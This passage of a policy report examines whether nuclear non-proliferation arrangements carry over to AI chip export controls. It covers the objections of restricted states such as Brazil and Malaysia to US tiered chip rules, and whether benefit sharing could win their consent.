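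An ordinary member that fully complied with the chip agreement might still not be on equal terms with the founders. In the same paper, Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies pool their money and companies in a joint project for frontier AI, which might eventually carry out the largest training runs at a single site. He treats this project as a separate institution, and a country could support the chip agreement without supporting the project. If both existed, Brazil could comply with the agreement and buy chips, while the most advanced models came from a project whose members were chosen because they were allies of the United States.

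Chip producers have a further advantage, because the other members would find it hard to punish them. If Kenya broke the rules, members could stop its chip imports with almost no harm to themselves, but they could not cut off the Netherlands completely without losing the only supplier of the machines that make advanced chips. Belfield argues that allies with essential resources could use this kind of leverage to bargain with Washington for a place in the joint project. He doubts they could push very far, since the East Asian producers depend on American military protection.

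The United States would be harder still to discipline. In 2024 Belfield pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as the beginning of an American regulatory system, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the Secure Chips Agreement had been in force, a strict agency might have had to declare its most powerful member non-compliant, which would have required Taiwan to stop shipping Nvidia's chips to American data centres.

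## Does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI chips?

O'Keefe named his plan after Atoms for Peace, and Belfield modelled his on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Many other researchers make the same comparison. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT, with its inspectors, one of the clearest precedents.

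Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, think the comparison misleads governments. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology, no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, and strategic value that rises gradually. They focus on whether nuclear-style controls would work, but each difference also affects what a restricted country could reasonably accept.

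### AI has many more uses

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is still the bomb. Most AI, by contrast, is commercial, and even armies use much of it for tasks such as logistics. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the fear that a model could help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction, but they argue that having more physics PhDs also brings a country closer to such weapons, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

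A regime could still leave most of these uses alone. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. If trends continue, he expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A hospital using AI to read X-rays needs far less, so a regime could monitor the largest clusters without monitoring the hospital, much as the NPT permits reactors but forbids bombs.

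How well this works depends on the amount of computing power at which the danger starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, fear that AI smarter than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. A university department might own that much hardware, which is worth about $500,000. The chips in a large cluster that train a frontier model can also be used to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year, so a cap on them limits both training and ordinary use.

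Countries lose more from being denied AI chips than from being denied nuclear technology, because chips have more uses. A country without reactors can get the same electricity from gas or sunlight, but a country without training chips has poorer substitutes. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that cheap access to a foreign model does not give a country the capacity to train models or adapt them to its own language and institutions. He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and his main concern is the Global South. If he is right, a chip regime has to offer more safety or more compensation than the NPT did to justify the same degree of exclusion.

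### Can anyone control the input?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They doubt that chips qualify, because smugglers already take Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

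For now, though, chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips can also be counted. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* relays the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's case for a deal between the United States and China. It estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

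Smuggling matters less if the aim is to limit the largest clusters. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that is roughly 4,000 to 5,000 chips, or a tenth of what the diffusion rule would have let Malaysia buy openly over three years. There are presumably other networks, but supplying a frontier developer would take many times that number of chips.

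The objection gets stronger with time. A bomb will always need plutonium or enriched uranium, but new chipmakers may emerge. Hidden chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and a trained model can be copied, which has no nuclear parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor chips or enforce rules on them. The ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

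Coe and Vaynman argue that most NPT members complied willingly. A chip regime that relied only on scarce supply would lack that willing majority, and it would lose its leverage over members as soon as a rival sold comparable chips. The producing countries therefore have a practical reason to offer terms that others would still accept once they could buy chips elsewhere.

### Where to draw the line, and for how long

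Even one crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such threshold, since a somewhat better model is just somewhat more useful. They acknowledge that superintelligence might create one by giving its inventor a lasting lead, but they consider this unproven.

Scher and colleagues base their proposal on the possibility that AI becomes catastrophic beyond some point. If there is such a point, a limit only has to stop developers short of it, and it doesn't matter that systems just above and just below the limit look alike. But nobody knows where that point is. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty of this kind, compares the situation to approaching a cliff without being able to see the edge.

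The proposed limits differ accordingly. Belfield would regulate training runs from about 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences above 10^24, and Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level, which is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a ban and a duty to notify serve different purposes. Still, a company planning a run of 10^25 operations would face no special rules under Belfield's plan and a ban under Scher and colleagues' plan.

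Any line that divides countries by how many AI chips they have looks arbitrary. The NPT's cut-off date was hard on India, but it rested on a fact, since each country either had or had not exploded a nuclear device by then. No such fact separates a country with 49,000 H100s from one with 50,000. A chip quota passes the test of public criteria because governments can look it up, but they will struggle to get a convincing reason for the number. Chip counts vary gradually, so they suit gradual duties much better, like those in the American draft of early 2026, which rose with the size of the order.

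Fixed limits also go out of date. Ansari reports that the computing power used for leading training runs has doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. At that rate, a limit set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run's size in two years, and less than a thousandth in five. A restricted country would fall further behind each year without anyone deciding that it should.

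The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has not needed regular updates, because what counted as a nuclear weapon in 1970 still counts as one today. Its members have never amended it. A chip regime would need new technical thresholds every year or two as chips improve, and whoever set them would hold much of the power. A say in revising the rules would therefore matter more to a restricted country under a chip regime than it has under the NPT.

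### Giving up something already in use

Most states that joined the NPT had no nuclear weapons and gave up the option of acquiring them. Their factories and hospitals ran as before, and the treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. A chip regime, by contrast, would limit something companies already buy for ordinary business. A quota could, for example, stop a Malaysian company from finishing a data centre it had begun.

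The contrast is weaker for the many countries that have no training chips. A high limit would take away nothing that Kenya uses today, so Kenya, like most of the NPT's first members, would be giving up a capability it doesn't have. But Kenya could expect that capability to make its farms and banks more productive later, whereas few governments in 1968 expected such gains from a bomb. The immediate losses would fall on countries in between, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which have growing data-centre industries. The regime would also need some of these countries to help stop smuggling.

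Permitted and forbidden uses of chips are also harder to tell apart. Uranium enrichment serves both reactors and bombs, but a reactor and a bomb are different objects. The same chips can train a crop-forecasting model or one that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. Ansari cites software that used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even a perfect version would show only that someone was training a model, not what the model was for.

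### What could the leading states promise in return?

The NPT's five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. They have not disarmed, but the promise let other states treat the inequality as temporary and gave them grounds for complaint when it lasted. An equivalent promise for AI would have to bind the leading states to reduce their advantage, either by limiting what they build or by letting others catch up.

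None of the three tiered plans of 2023 and 2024 contains a promise like the NPT's promise of disarmament. Under all three, leading states would regulate their own AI companies, but a well-regulated company can stay ahead indefinitely. The benefit sharing in Chips for Peace might narrow the gap, though it is closer to the NPT's promise of peaceful technology than to disarmament. Belfield admits that critics may accuse his Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, of creating an unfair divide. None of the agreement's four phases requires the founders to train smaller models, and his separate proposal for a joint allied project could increase their lead.

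The MIRI draft comes closer, because its limits apply to the United States and China too. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft's first article is modelled on the NPT's. Unlike the NPT, which lets five states keep building the weapons it denies to others, the draft forbids every member to develop superintelligence. This ban is also more exact than the NPT's duty to negotiate, since inspectors could check compliance from the first day.

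Even so, the draft would freeze the leaders' advantage. American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had trained before the ban, including some far above the new limit, while a Brazilian company could no longer train one to match them. The United States and China would also be the governing council's only initial members, and the coalition would deny chips to states that stayed out. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

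AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, would do more to let others catch up. The group recommends this scenario rather than predicting it. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, all companies would face the same gradually rising limit on computing power, and middle powers would receive a share of compute for joining. The planners expect that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Most countries would still have no such company. The United States and China would eventually hold a large privilege over other members, because each could halt the chips in the world's AI data centres.

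Leading states have reasons to refuse even this much. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to avoid their enforcement, so shared AI rules would mainly hold back the United States. A promise would also have to bind private companies, because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out, governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge that AI needs. AI's wide usefulness gives restricted states a better claim to a promise, but it also makes the promise harder to get. Washington and Moscow could scrap thousands of warheads without closing a civilian industry, whereas a limit on AI training would restrict some of the most valuable products that companies in the leading states sell.

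The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would not limit any country, but the two governments would need the verification before either could trust the other's promise.

### Which lessons transfer

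Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The political lessons transfer best, since they don't depend on the properties of uranium. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Similarly, China would probably reject a chip regime that it saw as protecting an American lead.

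A second lesson comes from the NPT's disarmament clause, a promise with no deadline or measure of progress. The clause helped win consent to the treaty in 1968 but later became the non-nuclear members' main grievance. Leading AI states could make a better promise, with numbers and dates, because compute can be counted.

Nuclear-style controls on physical supplies carry over to AI chips only in part, and probably only while there are few producers. Their least controversial use is against criminals and terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens securing AI chips to keeping bomb material from terrorists. That aim justifies checks on suspicious buyers everywhere, but it is a much weaker justification for a quota on a whole country. Moral stigma may be harder to carry over. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, sees merit in a treaty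 that would stigmatise dangerous AI as the NPT stigmatised nuclear weapons, but he expects governments to struggle to agree on which of AI's many dangers to put first.

The NPT's permanent classes do not carry over to AI chips. The treaty could fix its two classes by a single date because the technology that mattered was easy to define, changed slowly and played little part in most countries' economies. None of this is true of AI chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that is already widespread. A regime that gave up the nuclear model could still have tiers. Trager and colleagues also started from the aviation organisation, but their plan would shut uncertified countries out of members' markets.

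## What do states in the restricted classes object to?

India could protest the unequal classes in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by refusing to join. Governments subject to American chip rules have no such option, because the rules apply without their agreement. They can comply, negotiate, complain or look for another supplier, and several have done more than one at once.

Officials, companies and scholars who object to the rules make five main complaints. They say the rules deny the equality of sovereign states, hold back poorer economies and bind countries that had no part in writing them. They also fear lasting dependence on foreign technology, and some suspect that the security argument hides a commercial motive. Governments in the restricted countries have generally been more guarded than the scholars and companies there.

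### Few governments protested against the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports in more than a hundred countries. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, claims that it "drew no meaningful public reaction". He thinks it endangered India's plans to expand its computing power. He thinks it also endangered the European Union's joint projects, because it split the Union's members between two tiers. But he saw no sign that leaders in the affected countries took up the issue. He argues that they did not see how a cap would harm them because they had not grasped how fast AI was advancing.

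Leicht overstates the silence, because the European Commission objected publicly to "second-tier status". The Union also had a grievance that India did not. Goods cross its internal borders without customs checks, so a cap on Poland but not Germany would have divided its single market.

Governments may also have stayed silent because they could reasonably wait to see what happened. The caps were far above what most countries could use, companies had until May 2025 to comply, and a new American administration took office within days of the rule's publication. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they accepted their tiers.

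### The remote access rule drew quicker answers

The rule of November 2026 named Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and took effect three days after its announcement, which made waiting harder. Malaysia was the most accommodating. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV, "We will comply." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia was also discussing the rule with Washington and had promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted.

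Singapore began talks with the United States about "trusted access" for Singapore-based companies, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Singaporean officials said they would not tolerate companies that used their presence in the country to evade foreign export controls, IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports. Indonesia said in a statement quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that it was reviewing the rule, was open to "technical dialogue" about how it would apply, and was drafting a framework to stop the diversion of sensitive goods.

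Brazil's government played the rule down at first. It said in a note that the measure required authorisation but was not a ban, and that it could not yet judge the effect on imports. It also set up a task force under two ministers to assess that effect, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Unnamed officials quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* said the rule had caused no great concern so far, though they did not rule out negotiating or contesting it. They also acknowledged that American control over the chip supply gives Washington a great deal of influence.

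Only China condemned the rule outright. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

### Sovereignty: who decides what a Brazilian data centre may do?

One objection based on sovereignty is that the tiers rank countries. A contributor to The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, wrote in January 2025 that the diffusion rule implied "a new, two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominate the rest. The contributor pointed to the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement that buyers in the middle group could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Approved companies from those countries could not use their chips to build frontier models, and cloud companies from the United States and its partners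 could not rent them the capacity to do so. Even a country that met every condition would therefore have had to stay behind the frontier.

Another complaint is about control. Antonelli (2026), who directs the Atlantos institute, argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* that the November rule makes a commercial relationship permanently subject to political authorisation. Brazil can still negotiate, Antonelli says, but its freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power.

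China uses the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" for a country applying its laws to conduct outside its borders. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company, using chips made in Taiwan. The rental may involve no American company, but above a certain size the operator's chip supplier needs an American licence. Guo complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, and he was right about that, whether or not Washington's reasons were good.

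Defenders of tiers reply that sovereignty includes the right to choose one's customers. Antonelli accepts much of this, calling the security justification serious and saying that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. A seller can also attach conditions to a sale, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. This argument partly applies even to the rule's reach into existing data centres, since operators that already serve the Chinese companies the rule covers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.

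But the right to choose one's customers does little to justify penalties on whole countries. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), a country that tolerates evasion may face restrictions on imports and new barriers to buying other kinds of semiconductors. A government under that threat has to police its own companies for American purposes or accept losses in unrelated trade.

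### Development: a shortage or a prohibition?

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while some companies and countries raced ahead. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the same summit that capacities were most lacking in the Global South, "be it compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources". Uribe Terán (2025) reports both speeches in *The AI Race*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

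Most of the shortage both men described would remain even if Washington stopped requiring licences for chip exports, so Modi asked for technology transfer, training and money. Export rules cause an additional loss, mainly for countries that already have the money to buy chips.

Malaysia is the clearest case. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the November rule could lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points at worst, for example from about 5% to about 4.8%. This worst case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

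The loss is much larger for the companies concerned. IBTimes UK reports that shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement. Delay alone can be expensive. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that a developer who can't tell a lender when the chips will arrive has to wait for the loan.

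Economists in Brazil worry more about the AI the country would be unable to develop. Igor Lucena, a researcher at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's economics institute, expects that without the best chips Brazil could develop only AI of low and medium complexity. Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil* also reports his view that the restrictions may be among the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. He seems to assume that Washington will refuse most licences, which nobody could know on the day of the announcement.

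A defender of the rule can answer that using AI matters more for development than hosting it. Hendrichs notes that companies in Southeast Asia can still use AI through American cloud providers. In his view, the rule instead hurts the region's hopes of hosting the computing itself.

The contributor to The Diplomat argued that a national cap of about 50,000 chips would not stop anyone, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a leading model with a little over 2,000. This unintentionally supplies another reply to the objection, since if it was true, the cap would have done little harm to development and could hardly have created a two-tiered world. DeepSeek's chip count is also a poor guide to later years, because leading training runs have grown quickly since then and a country needs many more chips to run models for its whole population.

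The measured losses are therefore modest. The larger claim, that countries which do not build AI will stay poor, may be right, but CIMB's estimate covers only one year, so it is not evidence either way.

### Who had a say in the rules?

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations that often speaks jointly with China, has made the most developed case about voice. In March 2025 Iraq spoke for the group in talks on two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. As Uribe Terán describes its position, the group wanted:

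- an intergovernmental structure for these bodies, with equitable representation and a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility;
- two tracks within the Dialogue, one in which governments would discuss regulation and set standards, and another in which companies, researchers and others would discuss technical and ethical questions;
- a separate forum for the Dialogue, so that it would not become an item at some existing meeting.

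The separate track for governments matters because it would keep standard-setting among states, where small countries are formally equal to large ones. In a mixed forum, the companies and countries with the most expertise would probably dominate.

Okolo and Raji's study of AI governance extends the complaint beyond the United States. They point out that the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's AI Act are spreading as models for other countries, although most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in drafting them. The European Union has therefore been on both sides of this argument, since seventeen of its members were in the diffusion rule's middle group and its own law influences countries that had no vote on it.

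Even an inclusive version of the UN Dialogue would not resolve the complaint about chips. A March 2025 draft gave it two chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, and opened it to every member state. But its tasks were to share good practice, encourage cooperation and help countries build capacity. A Malaysian delegate could criticise the list of five countries there, but only the American government could change the list.

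Washington can say that it listens to other governments because they may comment on the November rule. A long public consultation would also have given smugglers time to stockpile chips, which is a reasonable excuse for issuing a rule without warning. But that doesn't explain why the countries on the list should have no vote when officials revise it.

Leicht instead replies that most governments did not use the influence they had. He credits the United Arab Emirates with the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power, because it persuaded Washington to change its terms. The Emirates' success shows that the rules were negotiable, but the country could offer money and energy on a scale that few others can match. Kenya, for example, would have had much less to offer.

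Some observers suspected that Washington had its negotiations with China in mind. The Commerce Department announced the rule shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that it could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". If he is right, Washington and Beijing could decide Brazil's access to chips without Brazil taking part in the talks.

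### Dependence on someone else's technology

In April 2026, seven months before the United States put Brazil on its list, Brazil's acting science minister, Luis Fernandes, announced an agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek to develop language models. He said that countries that do not develop their own AI capacity will depend on outside technology at a time when access to it may be limited, according to Brasil 247's *Governo firma acordo com China para desenvolver inteligência artificial nacional*.

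According to Okolo and Raji, countries that cannot build their own AI systems adopt ones that foreign developers trained mostly on Western data, and these often suit local conditions badly. Foreign companies then take over the market, and local ones find it harder to start. Okolo and Raji call this dependence a contemporary form of technological colonialism.

The November rule could strengthen this pattern because it exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent company from the licence requirement. Dyah Ayu, a researcher at the Indonesian think tank CELIOS, thinks this matters more than whether investors move elsewhere. She fears that Indonesian operators will find it harder to build their own capacity and "end up merely becoming customers of global providers". Indonesia might then control fewer of its data centres, even if it had as many as before.

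Defenders of the tiers can fairly point out that countries depended on foreign suppliers for chips before the rules existed. A Brazilian company that bought Nvidia chips freely in 2024 already relied on one foreign designer and one Taiwanese manufacturer. The United States also relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but it has much more bargaining power with Taiwan and the Netherlands than Brazil has with the United States.

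Brazil's plans show how far a large developing country can get in building AI computing capacity. In August 2026 the government announced investments of 2.3 billion reais, about $444 million. Slightly more than half was for a computing project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek, and about 1 billion reais was for a supercomputer. Officials quoted in La Nación's *Brasil invertirá US$444 millones en IA* expected Nvidia to win the supercomputer contract. The government said its strategy was not to depend on any single company, technology or country.

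Correio Braziliense's *União anuncia pacote de R$ 2,2 bilhões para ampliar soberania digital* (2026) reports, in Portuguese, that President Lula said at the launch of Brazil's digital sovereignty package, "Neither the Chinese nor the Americans are better than us." Yet the package relies on both for the next several years. Its project to design Brazilian chips is planned over 10 to 15 years, and even that project involves partners in Barcelona. After the November rule, Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* reported that a state computing company was negotiating for Huawei chips while still buying from Nvidia.

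So Brazil is mostly trying to have two suppliers, a more modest aim than independence. For a country in that position, a tier is objectionable because it gives one supplier's government a veto. China's government could in principle use the same power over buyers of Huawei chips, and Fernandes's argument applies equally to that risk.

### Is security the real reason?

ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that the November rule's exemption for American-owned companies could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones.

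Guo more broadly accused the United States of having "overstretched the concept of national security" to suppress China's high-tech industries. Lucena suspects that Brazil's place on the list reflects American displeasure with the country's regulation of large technology companies and with Lula's criticism of Washington.

The US Commerce Department says computing power in the listed countries could help train models for military and intelligence work, including cyber espionage and weapons development, according to Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). These reasons can be partly checked, and evidence from Southeast Asia supports them. Hendrichs, who does not work for the American government, says most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the last two years passed through the region. Indonesia has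 no dedicated export-control law, so a company there can re-export a chip without clear legal consequences.

The case against Brazil looks weaker. Exame reports that Washington included it because its data-centre industry is growing fast and because Huawei runs cloud services there. The American government does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Fast growth and Huawei's presence may well raise the risk of diversion, but they would also be reasons to list Brazil if the motive were commercial. Lucena's theory of a quarrel over Brazilian regulation, however, cannot explain why Singapore is on the same list.

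That exemption is the best evidence of a commercial motive, although the companies it favours are also subject to American courts. One way to distinguish commercial from security motives would be to ask Washington to extend the exemption to local operators that accept monthly reports, audits and checks on their customers. If Washington agreed, the security explanation would be much more convincing. If it refused operators whose precautions matched those of their American rivals, ABES would have good reason to think that the rule was also meant to protect market share.

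The answer matters less to Malaysia's government than to Malaysian companies. Amir observed that Western companies dominate Malaysia's largest data centres and use them mostly for their own needs. Many of these companies presumably qualify for the exemption, so their investment can continue while local competitors bear most of the burden of the restrictions.

### Equal treatment or a better tier?

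The restricted states agree on less than the Group of 77's joint statements suggest. China rejects Washington's authority to make such rules at all. Singapore is asking for its companies to count as trusted. This would move Singapore to a better tier but leave the tiers in place, with somebody still deciding who is trusted. The United Arab Emirates has already improved its position in this way.

Conduct-based criteria also divide these states. Singapore and Malaysia have export-control laws, while Thailand has not fully applied its own framework and Indonesia relies on scattered rules. A regime that ranked countries by the quality of these controls would favour Singapore, so it has less reason than Indonesia to object to ranking. Maria Monica Wihardja, an economist at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, called the rule "a good wake-up call" that could make the region more attractive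 to investors if governments improved their laws. Her response suggests that she does not think ranking states is wrong in principle.

Restricted states also have an incentive to compete with one another. Gilbert suggested that Singapore could end up looking more attractive to investors who value certainty, and part of that advantage would come from its neighbours looking riskier. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, advised his government to coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but each country might do better by reaching its own agreement with Washington before the others do.

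Of the restricted states, China is the hardest to include in a common front. Wihardja notes that Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral and have welcomed data-centre investment from both China and the United States. Chinese demand for rented computing power helped to pay for the region's boom. But the surest way for a listed country to regain Washington's trust is to show it keeps Chinese companies away from American chips. Malaysia has started to do this with the blacklisted firms. The Group of 77 and China can jointly demand a voice at the United Nations even as some of the group's members improve their access to chips by helping to limit China's.

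Brazil has kept more of its options open. In a study cited by Antonelli, the Brazilian Center for International Relations warns that choosing between Washington and Beijing would damage Brazilian industries. ABES wants the government to negotiate over cooperation on export controls, much as Singapore is doing. The officials quoted in Folha de Pernambuco had not excluded a challenge to the rule.

Clear criteria and a realistic way to move up a tier might satisfy Singapore, and perhaps Indonesia once it has passed the necessary law. They would not satisfy a government that denies Washington's right to set the criteria. Malaysia's promise to comply doesn't show whether it accepts that right, since a government can follow rules without accepting them as legitimate.

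## Can shared benefits win consent?

The United Arab Emirates got better terms under the American chip rules by offering Washington investment and cooperation. Under benefit sharing, the states with the most AI instead offer something to the states whose access they limit. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace relies partly on such offers to attract members that would otherwise see mainly drawbacks in joining.

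*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It identifies three motives. Some supporters want poorer countries to share in economic growth. Others want countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own needs. Leading AI states may also have geopolitical motives, such as keeping allies, winning markets from rivals or persuading others to adopt safety standards. A state that shares benefits to win consent has a geopolitical motive, but recipients will probably judge the offer by what it does for their growth and self-determination.

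### Resources, models or money

Leading states could share the resources that go into AI: computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. Several governments could build a common pool of chips, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Sharing resources does the most for self-determination, because recipients can build models for their own languages and institutions. It can also help growth. But resources may not stay where donors send them. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 remained there.

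Another form of shared benefit is access to finished models, through an app, a paid connection for software developers or a free download. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average person's monthly income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, or governments could subsidise the price, as donors do for vaccines. Cheaper access mainly helps growth, but it also advances the provider's geopolitical aims by building a foreign market for its companies. It does little for self-determination unless recipients can download and adapt the model.

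The third form is a share of the financial proceeds. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Money supports economic growth and lets recipients choose what to buy. In a shorter summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that money may not satisfy countries that want self-determination. A chip quota would worsen this problem, because a country at its limit could not spend the money on more chips.

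### A simple condition for joining

Whether a government accepts an offer depends partly on what it could get by refusing. In a simple model, a state joins a tiered regime if

pB + S > xC

where:

- B is the value of the promised benefit, and p is the chance that the state actually receives it;
- S is the security the state gains by joining;
- C is the value of unrestricted access to compute, and x is the chance of getting it outside the regime.

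Suppose B = 10, p = 0.5, S = 2 and C = 12. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7. If the state has an even chance of getting unrestricted access elsewhere (x = 0.5), staying out is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so it joins. If a rival supplier raises that chance to 0.7, staying out is worth 8.4 and the state refuses. The two options are worth the same when x = 7/12, or about 0.58.

The regime's founders could win this state back in two ways. They could make their promise more reliable, since at p = 0.7 joining is worth 9, which is more than 8.4. Or they could pressure the rival supplier until x fell back to 0.5. The state would join either way, but in the second case it would get 7, less than the 8.4 it could have expected before. No one could tell from its signature alone which method the founders had used.

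The security term, S, is easy to overestimate. It counts only the safety a state would lose by staying out. Kenya would get most of the protection from a worldwide limit on dangerous AI whether or not it joined, so its S may be close to zero. India's S could be larger, because the regime might fail without India. The founders could raise S by sharing defensive tools with members, such as AI that helps stop cyberattacks. But keeping these tools from outsiders would also make the founders less safe, since attacks can spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone.

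### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues describe five difficulties with benefit sharing, and each of them affects at least one term in the condition.

Sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly without help. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, and the price of using leading models was falling fast. A government has little reason to accept limits in return for something its citizens can already get, so B is small if sharing is redundant. But the market does not reach everyone equally. Moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The market also cannot supply chips that the rules forbid a country to buy.

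Benefits may also be very hard to share, because governments and companies would have to act against their own short-term interests. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. OpenAI was founded with a non-profit mission and later capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. By early 2025, it reportedly planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Even a donor that keeps its word may achieve little if it sends chips to a country without enough engineers or electricity to use them. Donors would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, for example equally among countries, which would favour small ones such as Luxembourg, or by population, which would favour large ones such as India.

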